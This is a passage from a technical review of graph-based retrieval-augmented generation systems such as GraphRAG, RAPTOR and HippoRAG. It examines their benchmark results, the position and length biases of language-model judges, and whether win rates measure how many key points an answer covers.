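| Northside tram | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Castle Hill | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| Brandt | 0 | 0.127 |
| Unstable ground | 0 | 0.079 |
| Harbour Bridge | 0 | 0.032 |

The tram's score, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × (0.317/2 + 0.127/2) = 0.444. Adding up the scores of the entities in each passage gives 0.889 for the route plan, 0.397 for the ground survey and 0.159 for the company profile. If the context has room for two passages, the answer model receives the route plan and the survey, even though the tram doesn't appear in the survey.

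The ranking depends on which names the question contains. If the question is only "Why did the city abandon the Northside tram?", every restart lands on the tram. The route plan then scores 0.917, while the survey and the company profile tie at 0.208. Both are one link away from the tram, and the method does not account for unstable ground being a likelier reason than a bridge the contractor once built.

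### When the question names nothing

Suppose someone searches the same archive with the question "What usually goes wrong with large building projects?" All three passages might be worth checking, but the question contains no named entity. There are therefore no query nodes, so every restart probability is zero and the formula gives every passage a score of zero.

The walk could restart at all five entities with equal probability. The route plan would then score 0.683 and the other two passages 0.392 each, but these scores would be the same for every question. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also tested a variant that averages the graph scores with ordinary embedding scores when a name in the question has no close match in the graph, but this variant also needs the question to contain a name. Embedding retrieval alone would give a ranking that depends on the question, but it would not use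 the graph.

A question with one name can also lose most of its meaning. The model extracted only "Windows 8" from a question about when a browser's version for Windows 8 became available, so the search had nothing about browsers or availability to guide it. The paper traced 48 of 100 errors on one multi-hop dataset to this first step.

Zhou and colleagues therefore class HippoRAG as suited to specific questions but not to abstract ones, such as how artificial intelligence influences modern education. They say the same of GraphRAG's local search, but they class its global search as suited only to abstract questions and RAPTOR as suited to both kinds. They classified the original HippoRAG, not its successor.

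Many synthesis questions name at least one entity. The question about why Kjaer Weis failed in a particular market names a company, and perhaps a country, from which HippoRAG can start its walk through the graph. HippoRAG should do best on such questions when the scattered evidence lies within a few links of the named entities. Even then, five passages can be too few for an answer with a dozen key points.

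### The 2024 multi-hop results

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared HippoRAG with ColBERTv2, an embedding retriever, and with RAPTOR built on the same retriever. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table shows the share of needed passages that each method retrieved in its top five results.

| Dataset | ColBERTv2 | RAPTOR | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 49.2% | 46.5% | 51.9% |
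| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.2% | 64.7% | 89.1% |
| HotpotQA | 79.3% | 75.6% | 77.7% |

HippoRAG's large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA is partly due to the dataset, which the paper describes as centred on entities and therefore well suited to the method. RAPTOR's scores may be low partly because the measure counts only source passages, not summaries that contain the same facts.

A stricter measure, closer to what a synthesis question requires, is the share of questions for which the top five passages included every one needed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this share was 75.7% for HippoRAG and 37.1% for ColBERTv2. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four linked facts, the shares were only 22.4% and 16.1%.

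The paper also includes a few questions that describe something by two traits, such as which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. The walk restarts at both Stanford and Alzheimer's, so a professor linked to both receives weight from each. HippoRAG ranked Thomas Südhof first, while ColBERTv2 returned three other people. These examples are few and hand-picked, so they can't show how often this works.

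### What HippoRAG 2 changed

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2, the same group's successor to HippoRAG. The new version keeps the triples, the synonym edges and the walk, but makes three changes.

- **Passages become nodes.** An edge connects each passage to every phrase extracted from it, and the walk scores passages directly. Every passage is also a starting node, weighted by its embedding similarity to the question.
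- **The whole question is matched to triples.** The embedding model compares the full question with the triples and retrieves the nearest five, so the question need not contain a name.
- **A language model filters the triples.** It keeps up to four that are relevant to the question. Their subjects and objects, at most five phrases in all, become starting nodes alongside the passages. If no triple survives, HippoRAG 2 skips the graph and returns the passages nearest to the question, as vector RAG does.

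For the question about large building projects, the nearest triples might include (Castle Hill, has, unstable ground). If the filter keeps that triple, the walk restarts at both "Castle Hill" and "unstable ground". If the filter rejects every triple, the system still returns passages that resemble the question.

Ordinary embedding similarity can direct much of the walk because thousands of passages each start with a small weight, whose sum can be large. For a question about the county of a footballer's birthplace, three phrases started with weights of about 1.0 each, while the nearest passage started with 0.05. But with 10,000 passages, an average weight of 0.001 would add up to 10, more than three times the phrases' total.

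The triples give the walk few starting points, which matters for broad questions. If 12 key points concern 12 different subjects, a walk that starts from five phrases cannot begin near all of them. Finding the remaining points depends on links from those phrases or on passages that resemble the question, and relying on resemblance has the same weakness as vector RAG.

Of the changes tested on three sets of multi-hop questions, matching the question to triples made the largest difference. HippoRAG 2 retrieved 87.1% of the needed passages in its top five results. This fell to 74.6% when it instead extracted names from the question, as the original HippoRAG did, to 81.0% without passage nodes, and to 86.4% without the filter. The paper did not repeat this comparison on broad questions, where passage nodes may matter more.

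Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, re-ran HippoRAG 2 on MuSiQue with a different embedding model. HippoRAG 2 found every needed passage for 30.5% of the questions, compared with 21.1% for the embedding model alone and 19.6% for RAPTOR. The graph helped with multi-hop questions in this test too, but HippoRAG 2 still missed at least one needed passage for more than two-thirds of them.

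They attribute this to hubs, which are nodes with very many links, such as "United States". On a sample of 100 questions, HippoRAG 2 gave 45.7% of its probability to the 1% of nodes with the heaviest links. Indexing fixes the link weights, as in the tram example, so the walk moves towards well-connected entities whether or not the question concerns them. Lau and colleagues had a language model reweight some links for each question, which raised the share of complete retrievals on MuSiQue from 30.5% to 34.6%.

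*Read the Route* (October 2026) still ranks passages with Personalized PageRank, and also lets the random walk restart at any passage, with probability proportional to that passage's similarity to the question.

Building the graph requires a language model to process more text than building RAPTOR's tree, but far less than building GraphRAG's index. Indexing the 11,656 passages of the MuSiQue corpus took 9.2 million input tokens with HippoRAG 2, 1.7 million with RAPTOR and 115.5 million with GraphRAG.

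### Factual, associative and "sense-making" tests

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG 2 on factual, associative and sense-making questions. Factual questions ask for a single fact, and associative questions are multi-hop. The paper describes sense-making as the ability to interpret larger, more complex or uncertain contexts, which sounds close to what a synthesis question requires.

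Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote the answers and indexed the text for the graph and tree systems. These systems all used the embedding model NV-Embed-v2, which on its own was also the strongest vector RAG baseline. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer.

| Test | Kind | Vector RAG | RAPTOR | GraphRAG | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
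| Natural Questions | factual | 61.9 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | factual | 55.7 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | associative | 45.7 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | associative | 61.5 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | associative | 75.3 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | associative | 9.8 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| NarrativeQA | sense-making | 25.7 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 16.3 | 25.9 |

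HippoRAG 2's clearest gains over vector RAG are on associative questions, where it leads by an average of 3.9 points. The paper's abstract reports a 7% improvement on associative tasks, which seems to refer to retrieval, because the share of needed passages in the top five results rose from 80.2% to 87.1% across three of these datasets. The answers improved by about half as much.

The other graph and tree systems mostly did worse than vector RAG, which used a much stronger embedding model than in the 2024 comparisons. RAPTOR scored 17 points lower than vector RAG on MuSiQue, and the original HippoRAG scored 12 points lower on HotpotQA.

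On the sense-making test, HippoRAG 2 beat vector RAG by only 0.2 points, far too little to show a difference on 293 questions. When GPT-4o mini built the index and wrote the answers, the lead was 1.0 point (25.2 to 24.2). The original HippoRAG scored 16.3, below the word-matching method BM25 at 18.3. The redesign therefore fixed a serious weakness, but only raised the system to the level of the embedding model it was built on.

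The test has 293 questions about ten long documents from NarrativeQA, cut into 4,111 passages. Some questions may require understanding a whole plot, but the test measures something narrower than its name suggests. Like RAPTOR's 2024 tests, it doesn't count how many key points an answer covers.

F1 penalises a fuller answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference has four words, a 40-word answer that includes all four has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.18. A four-word answer with two of the right words scores 0.5.

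Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also ran GraphRAG in a form unsuited to broad questions. They used its local search, set it to reply with a short phrase, and had a language model rephrase the result. They did not test global search, so the comparison does not show whether HippoRAG 2 covers more of a broad question's key points than GraphRAG does.

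## What did the first GraphRAG experiments show, and do win rates measure coverage?

In the 2024 paper that introduced GraphRAG, Edge and colleagues compared global search with vector RAG on broad questions and reported large gains in comprehensiveness. For each comparison, a language model read two answers and chose the better one. The researchers had no lists of key points to score against, so these gains don't directly measure answer coverage.

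### Six methods and 250 questions

The first corpus was about 1.0 million tokens of transcripts from *Behind the Tech*, a podcast in which Microsoft's chief technology officer talks to people in science and technology. The second was about 1.7 million tokens of news articles from 2013 to 2023, on subjects such as business, sport and health.

A language model generated the questions from a short description of each corpus, without access to the documents. It produced five kinds of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, or 125 questions per corpus. One question, for a technology journalist interested in regulation, was how the podcast's guests perceive the effect of privacy laws on technology. Another, for a teacher, was how educators can use the news articles to highlight the importance of health literacy. A model could generate a plausible answer to the teacher's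 question without access to the articles.

Edge and colleagues answered every question in six ways:

- Four versions of global search each used the community summaries from one level of the hierarchy, from the few root summaries at the top to the many at the lowest level.
- Direct summarisation applied the same map-reduce steps to the source chunks themselves, with no graph and no summaries written in advance.
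- Vector RAG put the nearest chunks into the context window until it was full.

All six used context windows of 8,000 tokens and nearly identical prompts. Direct summarisation is the most useful comparison for judging the graph because, like global search, it reads the whole corpus. Any advantage that comes simply from reading everything should therefore appear in both.

The judge received the question, the two answers and one of four criteria:

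- **Comprehensiveness:** how much detail the answer gives to cover all aspects of the question
- **Diversity:** how varied its perspectives and insights are
- **Empowerment:** how well it helps the reader understand the topic and make informed judgements
- **Directness:** how specifically and clearly it addresses the question

The judge could also declare a tie. Each comparison ran five times. A win scored 100 points, a tie 50 and a loss 0, and the win rate is the average score. Sixty wins, 24 ties and 16 losses in 100 comparisons would give a win rate of 72%.

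### What the judge preferred

The table shows how often the judge preferred each method to vector RAG on comprehensiveness. The last two columns come from a second experiment, which counted the factual claims in each answer.

| Method | Win rate, podcasts | Win rate, news | Claims per answer, podcasts | Claims per answer, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global search, root summaries | 72% | 72% | 32.2 | 34.2 |
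| Global search, second level | 75% | 75% | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| Global search, third level | 78% | 79% | 32.5 | 31.6 |
| Global search, lowest level | 79% | 79% | 32.3 | 33.1 |
| Direct summarisation | 83% | 80% | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Vector RAG | – | – | 26.5 | 25.2 |

All five methods that read the whole corpus beat vector RAG, with win rates of 72% to 83% on the podcasts and 72% to 80% on the news. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Direct summarisation, which uses no graph, had the highest win rate on each corpus, so most of the gain over vector RAG seems to come from reading the whole corpus.

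Global search did slightly better than direct summarisation in the judge's comparisons, winning 50% to 57% of the points on the podcasts and 56% to 64% on the news. The root summaries had no significant lead on either corpus. Global search's practical advantage is that it can take less computation, since the root summaries contain less than 3% as many tokens as the source text.

These win rates also don't rank the methods consistently. On the podcasts, the third level of summaries beat direct summarisation by 57% to 43%, but direct summarisation had the higher win rate against vector RAG (83%, compared with 78%). A method's win rate depends on its opponent, so subtracting win rates against different opponents doesn't give the gap between two methods.

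On diversity, the whole-corpus methods had win rates of 75% to 82% against vector RAG on the podcasts and 62% to 71% on the news. On directness, vector RAG always came out ahead, with win rates of 54% to 65%. Edge and colleagues included directness as a check, because a method that won on all four criteria would suggest a problem with the judging. The results show that the judge wasn't simply choosing the same side on every criterion. They don't rule out a preference for length, though, because we would expect a longer answer to win on comprehensiveness and lose on directness.

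Results on empowerment were mixed. Vector RAG beat the root summaries by 57% to 43% on both corpora, while the other summary levels were about even with vector RAG. When the researchers had a language model analyse the judge's reasons, they found that specific examples, quotations and citations mattered most. They suggest that better extraction prompts might keep more of these details in the index.

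### Counting claims

In the second experiment, Edge and colleagues used a program called Claimify instead of relying on a judge's preference. Claimify has a language model split an answer into simple factual claims. For example, a sentence saying that California and New York both introduced incentives for renewable energy contains two claims, one for each state. After removing duplicates within each answer, they had 47,075 claims, or about 31 per answer.

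On the news corpus, answers from root summaries contained 34.2 claims on average, 35% more than the 25.2 for vector RAG. On the podcasts, they contained 22% more. Answers from all the whole-corpus methods contained significantly more claims than those from vector RAG. But no level of GraphRAG differed significantly from direct summarisation, so this experiment gives no evidence that the graph itself led to more claims.

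The researchers measured diversity by grouping similarly worded claims and counting the groups. The whole-corpus methods again did not differ significantly from one another. On the news corpus, only the root summaries beat vector RAG at every similarity threshold, a weaker result than the judge's preferences suggested.

The paper also tested whether the judge chose the answer with more claims. The majority verdict across five runs gave a clear winner on comprehensiveness in only 33% of comparisons. The winner had more claims in 78% of those, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Most of the undecided comparisons were probably between two whole-corpus methods, which account for ten of the fifteen pairings.

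Vector RAG came last on both measures, but the other five methods ranked differently on each. On the news corpus, the root summaries produced the most claims but had the lowest win rate of those five.

### Why neither measure is coverage

Measuring answer coverage requires a list of key points, and neither experiment had one. Under the judge's instructions, a comprehensive answer should not leave out important points. But the judge received only the question and the two answers, not the corpus. The judge could therefore detect an omission only if the other answer included the missing point or if prior knowledge of the subject revealed it.

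One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. The question was which public figures the entertainment articles mention repeatedly. Vector RAG named Taylor Swift, Travis Kelce, Britney Spears and Justin Timberlake. GraphRAG gave a longer list that covered film, television, music, sport, gaming and digital media, and the judge preferred it for its range. To check that those people appeared repeatedly, the judge would have had to count mentions in the articles, which it couldn't do. If many of them appeared only once, the shorter list might be the better answer.

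Claim counts have a different problem, which is that they include every claim an answer makes, whether or not the question required it. Suppose two answers explain why a city abandoned its tram, and a complete answer has 12 key points. The first answer makes 34 claims, most of them about the cost overrun, and covers five key points. The second makes 25 claims and covers nine. The first answer makes 36% more claims, but its coverage is 42%, compared with 75% for the second.

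The claims may also be false. Claimify extracts verifiable statements but doesn't check them against the corpus, and some may come from the answer model's general knowledge. Edge and colleagues leave comparing how often the methods fabricate information to future work. The experiments show that reading the whole corpus produced answers with more material, and that a language model chose these answers more often. This makes higher coverage plausible on such broad questions, but the experiments didn't measure it.

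### A system that beat itself by 90 to 10

A judge's preference can also depend on things unrelated to content. In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), Zeng, Luo and colleagues answered the same questions twice with LightRAG, a graph-based system that looks up entities and relationships by keyword, and had a judge compare the two sets of answers. A fair comparison should come out about even. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one set won by 90% to 10%, and four other language models made the same mistake.

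The winning set had the advantages of longer answers and of always coming first in the prompt. The result also came from a single round of judging. Zeng and colleagues examined these three sources of error separately.

The judge favoured whichever answer came first, so reversing the order of two LightRAG answers could change the win rates by more than 30%.

Answer length affected win rates even after correcting for position. In comparisons of LightRAG answers that averaged about 200 tokens, a difference of only 25 tokens could open a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the two win rates, for example 76% to 24%, even when the core content was similar. Adding meaningless tokens to an answer could also improve its chances of winning.

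With position and length controlled, they compared plain vector RAG with FastGraphRAG, another graph-based system, five times on the same questions. Each system won twice and one trial was a tie, so a single trial could have shown either system winning or a tie.

All three apply to the 2024 experiments. Edge and colleagues repeated each judgement five times, which reduces random variation, but they don't report reversing the order of the answers or matching their lengths. GraphRAG's answers contained 22% to 35% more claims than vector RAG's, so they were presumably longer too, by far more than 25 tokens in 200. Part of the 72% to 79% win rate may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers. However, the order of the answers can't explain the difference in claim counts, so position bias alone doesn't explain vector RAG's last place.

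Zeng and colleagues then designed a corrected procedure. The judge scores each pair of answers in both orders, and the program averages the scores. If the answers differ in length, the system rewrites the shorter one, aiming for the length of the longer one. The procedure drops pairs that still differ by more than ten words after several adjustments, about 15% of all pairs. The judge can declare ties, and the whole comparison runs 25 times.

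The study applied this procedure to vector RAG and three graph-based systems, using 150 questions on each of three collections of textbook material. FastGraphRAG came first overall, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, vector RAG and LightRAG. The study did not include RAPTOR or HippoRAG, although FastGraphRAG, like HippoRAG, ranks what it retrieves with a form of PageRank.

Most of the differences were small. The study measures a system's lead as follows:

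relative win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

The lead is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 40 wins, 33 losses and 27 ties give a lead of 7 points. FastGraphRAG led LightRAG by 21 points, and Microsoft's GraphRAG led LightRAG by 11. Every other lead was below 8 points, including Microsoft's GraphRAG's lead over vector RAG.

LightRAG had the largest reversal. Its developers had reported a 66.7% win rate over vector RAG on the agriculture collection, but the corrected figure was 39.1%. The drop overstates the change, because the new comparison allows ties and the original did not. If 20% of the comparisons were ties, vector RAG won about 41%, which puts the two systems roughly level. The new questions may also account for some of the change.

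After the correction, all the graph-based systems, even LightRAG, still led vector RAG on comprehensiveness on the music collection, the largest of the three, although often more than half of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Vector RAG also did much worse on questions that required understanding many linked entities than on questions about one entity or relationship.

The procedure has weaknesses too. Asking a system to lengthen its answer changes the content, perhaps by adding key points or filler. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers in the main comparison. The judge still had no list of key points, so the corrected win rates measure preference more fairly but don't measure coverage.

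Zeng and colleagues also object to the questions in earlier tests. A language model given summaries of a Harry Potter novel produced questions such as which quantitative methods can predict box office success. Forty people rated how well the novel could answer a sample of such questions, and gave them 2.92 out of 5. Questions written from specific entities, relationships and passages scored 4.40. The objection applies to some of the 2024 questions, such as the one about health literacy. But replacing broad questions with specific ones changes what the test measures, and only a third of the new questions required combining information about many entities.

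### Reversing the order of two summaries

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) tested directly for position bias in comparisons involving Microsoft's GraphRAG. A judge compared GraphRAG's summaries with vector RAG's, seeing each pair in both orders. The summaries answered questions about meetings (the QMSum dataset) and short stories (ODSum-story). The table shows how often the judge preferred the summary from GraphRAG's global search.

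| Test | GPT-4o: global search first | GPT-4o: second | GPT-4o: average | GPT-5.4: global search first | GPT-5.4: second | GPT-5.4: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum, comprehensiveness | 59% | 0% | 29% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| QMSum, diversity | 91% | 91% | 91% | 59% | 56% | 57% |
| ODSum-story, comprehensiveness | 26% | 6% | 16% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| ODSum-story, diversity | 85% | 74% | 79% | 61% | 47% | 54% |

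In the first row, GPT-4o preferred the summary from global search 59% of the time when it came first and never when it came second. The average is 29.5%, which the paper gives as 29%. Testing only the first order would have shown GraphRAG winning on comprehensiveness, while testing only the second would have shown it never winning.

The swing was even larger for local search. On QMSum, GPT-4o preferred the local search summary for comprehensiveness 97% of the time when it came first and 12% when it came second. The average of 54% mostly reflects GPT-4o's preference for whichever summary came first, rather than a close contest.

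Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but the result still depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order than the older GPT-4o. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, global search's comprehensiveness win rate on QMSum fell from 29% to 3%, and its diversity win rate fell from 91% to 57%. Han and colleagues conclude that global search still improves diversity. The averages support this, but 57% and 54% are slim leads, while GPT-4o's verdicts suggested a very large one.

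The comprehensiveness rate of 3% does not necessarily contradict the 72% to 79% in the 2024 paper, because the two tests used different kinds of questions. Edge and colleagues asked about themes and trends across a whole corpus, while most of the questions used by Han and colleagues concern particular people or events, and each QMSum question concerns a single meeting. A high-level summary can easily omit what one participant said about one proposal, which may be all that is needed to answer the question. Han and colleagues point out this difference. They also describe their global search as retrieving high-level summaries by similarity to the question, whereas the 2024 paper describes an exhaustive reading.

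The QMSum result shows that global search can be much less comprehensive than vector RAG on specific questions, and that answer order and the choice of judge can each change a win rate by tens of percentage points. It doesn't refute the original finding about whole-corpus questions. Measuring how much of the original lead remains would require judging the 2024 answers again, in both orders and with a newer model.

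Evaluation practice has improved since then. Microsoft's *benchmark qed*, the documentation for an evaluation toolkit the company announced in June 2025, describes showing the judge each pair of answers in counterbalanced order. *GraphContainer* (2026), a platform for comparing graph-based RAG systems, runs every comparison twice with the order reversed. But these comparisons still measure preference rather than coverage. The main results in Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* announcement are still win rates, averaged over comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and relevance, so a system could raise its average without stating any more key points.

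### Changing the embedding model, the corpus and the date

Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, varied the embedding model, the corpus and the judge. They used 1,132 artificial requirements for aircraft software and 200 questions from MuSiQue, the multi-hop dataset on which HippoRAG was tested. The system they call GraphRAG starts from the eight chunks nearest to the question and follows links between documents for up to two steps. It has no community summaries, so its scores are weak evidence about Microsoft's system, but the findings about judges are relevant to any comparison of this kind.

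The judges, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, decided whether the retrieved text supported each answer. To see how consistent they were, the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 items twice on one day, it gave the same verdict 88% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.76. Eleven weeks later, GPT-5.4 agreed with its earlier verdicts on the same items only 56% of the time, a kappa of 0.14. GPT-4.1's agreement was no better than chance, and the share of answers it accepted had risen by 41 percentage points.

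Changing the embedding model altered 41% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, but it also changed the retrieved text and the answers in 94% of cases, so not all of the altered verdicts were errors. The eleven-week test is stronger evidence that the judge is unstable, because nothing in the input had changed. The verdicts were about whether an answer was supported, not which of two answers was better, so win rates may not drift by the same amount. Still, comparing scores that a language model gave months apart is risky, even if both papers name the same judge.

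Citation scores also depend on whether one counts every passage retrieved or only those the answer cites. In *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, which seems to describe an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Akarsu and Özdemir (2026) treated every retrieved passage as if the answer had cited it. On MuSiQue's two-hop questions, the graph system's citation F1 was 0.36 and vector RAG's was 0.44. When Akarsu and colleagues counted only the passages that the answers cited, the order reversed, with 0.84 for the graph system and 0.74 for vector RAG. The graph search had retrieved many irrelevant passages, but the answer model ignored most of them.

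Some rankings are more stable. Akarsu and colleagues found much the same pattern of citation scores with both embedding models, although the best system depended on the corpus and on the number of steps a question required. In *HyperSU* (2026), which introduces another graph-based system, three language models scored the accuracy of the same set of answers. The scores varied moderately, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The top system averaged 69.7 and its nearest rival 63.3, and judges may agree more easily on a lead that large.

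### Preference, coverage and length at TREC 2026

The 2026 RAG track at TREC is a more direct test of whether preference reflects coverage, because it scored the same reports for both. Systems had to write cited reports of up to 1,024 words in response to 119 requests. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of one team's seven systems, which search repeatedly and do not use GraphRAG, RAPTOR or HippoRAG.

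Before the official scoring, the team had a language model compare six of its systems with the organisers' baseline. The win rates broadly separated strong systems from weak ones, and the system that won no comparisons also had the lowest official coverage. But ranking the systems by win rate put 3 to 5 of the 15 pairs in a different order from the official coverage rankings. With only six systems, the agreement between the win-rate and coverage rankings was not statistically significant.

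The team's judges had the same weaknesses as those in the earlier studies. On 20 requests, replacing one version of GPT-5.6 with another as judge raised a system's win rate from 17.5% to 45%. In another comparison, a system won 37.7% of the decided cases when its report came first and 76.7% when it came second. GPT-4o had favoured the first answer, so one can't correct for position bias by assuming it always favours the same position.

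Human preferences did not reliably follow coverage either. On the first 17 requests that NIST evaluated, assessors compared whole reports and preferred the team's system based on GLM-5, an open-weight model, to its GPT-5.6 system on 13 requests, although the GLM-5 system covered 82% of the key points and the GPT-5.6 system covered 89%. On a request about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered 33% of the points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6 report covered 83% and won six.

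The GLM-5 reports were shorter on 15 of the 17 requests and easier to read on all 17, but Zendel and colleagues could not establish that either property explained the preference. On a second set of 25 requests, assessors listed key points before comparing the reports, and the preference shifted towards the GPT-5.6 system, which had the higher coverage. The shift could be due to chance or to the different requests, so it is only weak evidence that listing key points first brings preference closer to coverage.

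Coverage scores also tended to rise with length among reports on the same request. The average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 on the first 17 requests, which used lists of key points based on human judgement, and 0.72 on the other 25, for which a language model wrote the lists. (A correlation of 1 would mean that coverage always rose with length, and 0 would mean no relationship.) On the lists written by the model, the system with the shortest reports, averaging 389 words, covered 11% of the points. The four systems that averaged 830 to 937 words covered 56% or 57%.

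Longer reports have room for more points, so some correlation between length and coverage is to be expected and need not be an error, unlike the judge's preference for padded answers. But the systems also used different models. The four with the longest reports all used the same strong model, while the one with the shortest used weaker models, so the correlation can't show how much coverage a system would gain just by writing more. The automatic scoring also didn't penalize verbosity within the 1,024-word limit. If a graph-based system covers more key points than vector RAG in a much longer answer, part of its lead may therefore come from the answer's length rather than the system's index.

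## What do controlled comparisons find about the key points each system covers?

Edge and colleagues could not measure answer coverage in 2024 because they had no lists of key points. GraphRAG-Bench, a test set by Xiang and colleagues, has such a list for each of its broad questions, and the paper reports scores for GraphRAG, RAPTOR and both versions of HippoRAG. On summary questions about novels, HippoRAG retrieved 91% of the evidence and vector RAG retrieved 73%, but their answers covered almost the same share of the key points, 86% and 84%. GraphRAG's answers covered 76% of the key points on novels but only 23% on medical text, where vector RAG's answers covered 79%.

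### How GraphRAG-Bench builds and scores its questions

The test has 4,076 questions on two corpora. One contains treatment guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. These guidelines are tightly organised and full of defined terms. The other contains novels from before the twentieth century, which often leave the links between events implicit. Xiang and colleagues picked lesser-known novels so that language models would be less likely to know them from training.

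The questions come in four levels. The table gives an example of each and the average number of facts that a question requires.

| Level | Example | Facts, novels | Facts, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | The region of France where Mont St. Michel lies | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Complex reasoning | How one character's agreement with another relates to views of England's rulers | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Contextual summary | What John Curgenven, a Cornish boatman, does for visitors to the region | 3.5 | 5.1 |
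| Creative generation | A newspaper article retelling a scene with Curgenven and a trip along the coast | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Each fact is a triple like those HippoRAG extracts, such as (Castle Hill, has, unstable ground). Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract entities and relations from the corpus, then linked the triples into chains. They instructed a language model to write questions from these chains using only the information in the triples. Language models and human reviewers then checked that the corpus supports the triples and that the triples support the answers. Finally, GPT-4.1 added background from the source passage to questions that lacked context.

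Writing key points as triples could favour systems that index triples, and may leave out points that take a paragraph to explain. Rewriting the questions could favour vector RAG, because a question that includes background from its source passage probably has an embedding closer to that passage's.

The two main scores are evidence recall and answer coverage. The paper computes them over lists with different names, "reference claims" and "reference evidences", which may not match item for item. It is therefore safer to compare systems on one score than to compare one system's recall with its coverage.

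### Summary questions: more evidence, little more coverage

The next table gives both scores for the contextual summary questions. The vector RAG system uses a reranker.

| System | Novels: evidence recall | Novels: coverage | Medical: evidence recall | Medical: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 73% | 84% | 86% | 79% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 82% | 76% | 60% | 23% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 90% | 81% | 89% | not given |
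| RAPTOR | 76% | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| HippoRAG | 91% | 86% | 83% | 63% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 83% | 71% | 77% | 46% |

On the novels, HippoRAG leads vector RAG by 18 points in evidence recall but only 2 points in coverage. Questions average 3.5 facts each, so 2 points is less than a tenth of a fact per answer. The tables give no margins of error, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

HippoRAG's higher recall may not come from its graph alone, because it could also retrieve more text, which can contain more evidence. Xiang and colleagues used the same embedding model and GPT-4o mini as the answer model for every system, but otherwise kept each system's default settings. Vector RAG retrieved five chunks of 256 tokens, while HippoRAG could retrieve 20 passages of up to 1,200 tokens.

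RAPTOR's coverage is close to vector RAG's, 1.3 points lower on the novels and 0.3 points lower on the medical text. Its summaries made little difference to the number of key points covered on these questions.

The differences are much larger on the medical text. If each triple counts as one key point, vector RAG's answers left out about one of the five points on average, HippoRAG's about two, HippoRAG 2's nearly three and GraphRAG's about four. HippoRAG retrieved almost as much of the evidence as vector RAG, so missing evidence can't explain most of HippoRAG's shortfall.

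The paper's main table includes GraphRAG only in local search, the mode for questions about particular things. Global search results are in an appendix. On the novels, global search's coverage was 5 points higher than local search's but 3 points lower than vector RAG's. The appendix gives no coverage score for global search on the medical questions, but it reports that global search had an answer accuracy of 20% on them, against 66% for vector RAG.

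GraphRAG's 23% is weak evidence about how it would do on medical text when its index works properly. GraphRAG's local search also did badly on medical questions that ask for a single fact, with an accuracy of 39% compared with 65% for vector RAG. On the novels, the gap on such questions was about half as large. Something more basic than synthesis seems to have gone wrong on the medical corpus, perhaps in building the graph or in matching questions to entities. The settings in the appendix look ordinary: chunks of 1,000 tokens, communities of at most ten entities and community summaries of up to 2,000 tokens. GraphRAG again had the lowest coverage on the medical corpus when the researchers switched to a different answer model, so the result isn't limited to one run.

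### Creative tasks: the longest lists of key points

Creative tasks require seven facts on average for the novels and ten for the medical text, which is closer to the dozen key points of the tram example. They also ask for unusual kinds of answers, such as a diary entry, a news report or a doctor's referral letter. A model writing in character may leave out a fact because it doesn't suit the style.

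| System | Novels: evidence recall | Novels: coverage | Medical: evidence recall | Medical: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 40% | 40% | 45% | 59% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 54% | 36% | 67% | 39% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 83% | 30% | 85% | 14% |
| RAPTOR | 59% | 36% | 73% | 64% |
| HippoRAG | 66% | 39% | 82% | 66% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42% | 31% | 61% | 52% |

HippoRAG and RAPTOR had their clearest lead over vector RAG on the medical tasks, where their coverage was 7 and 5 percentage points higher. With ten facts per task, that is about 0.7 and 0.5 of a fact. On the novels, vector RAG had the highest coverage of all the systems, although it retrieved the least evidence.

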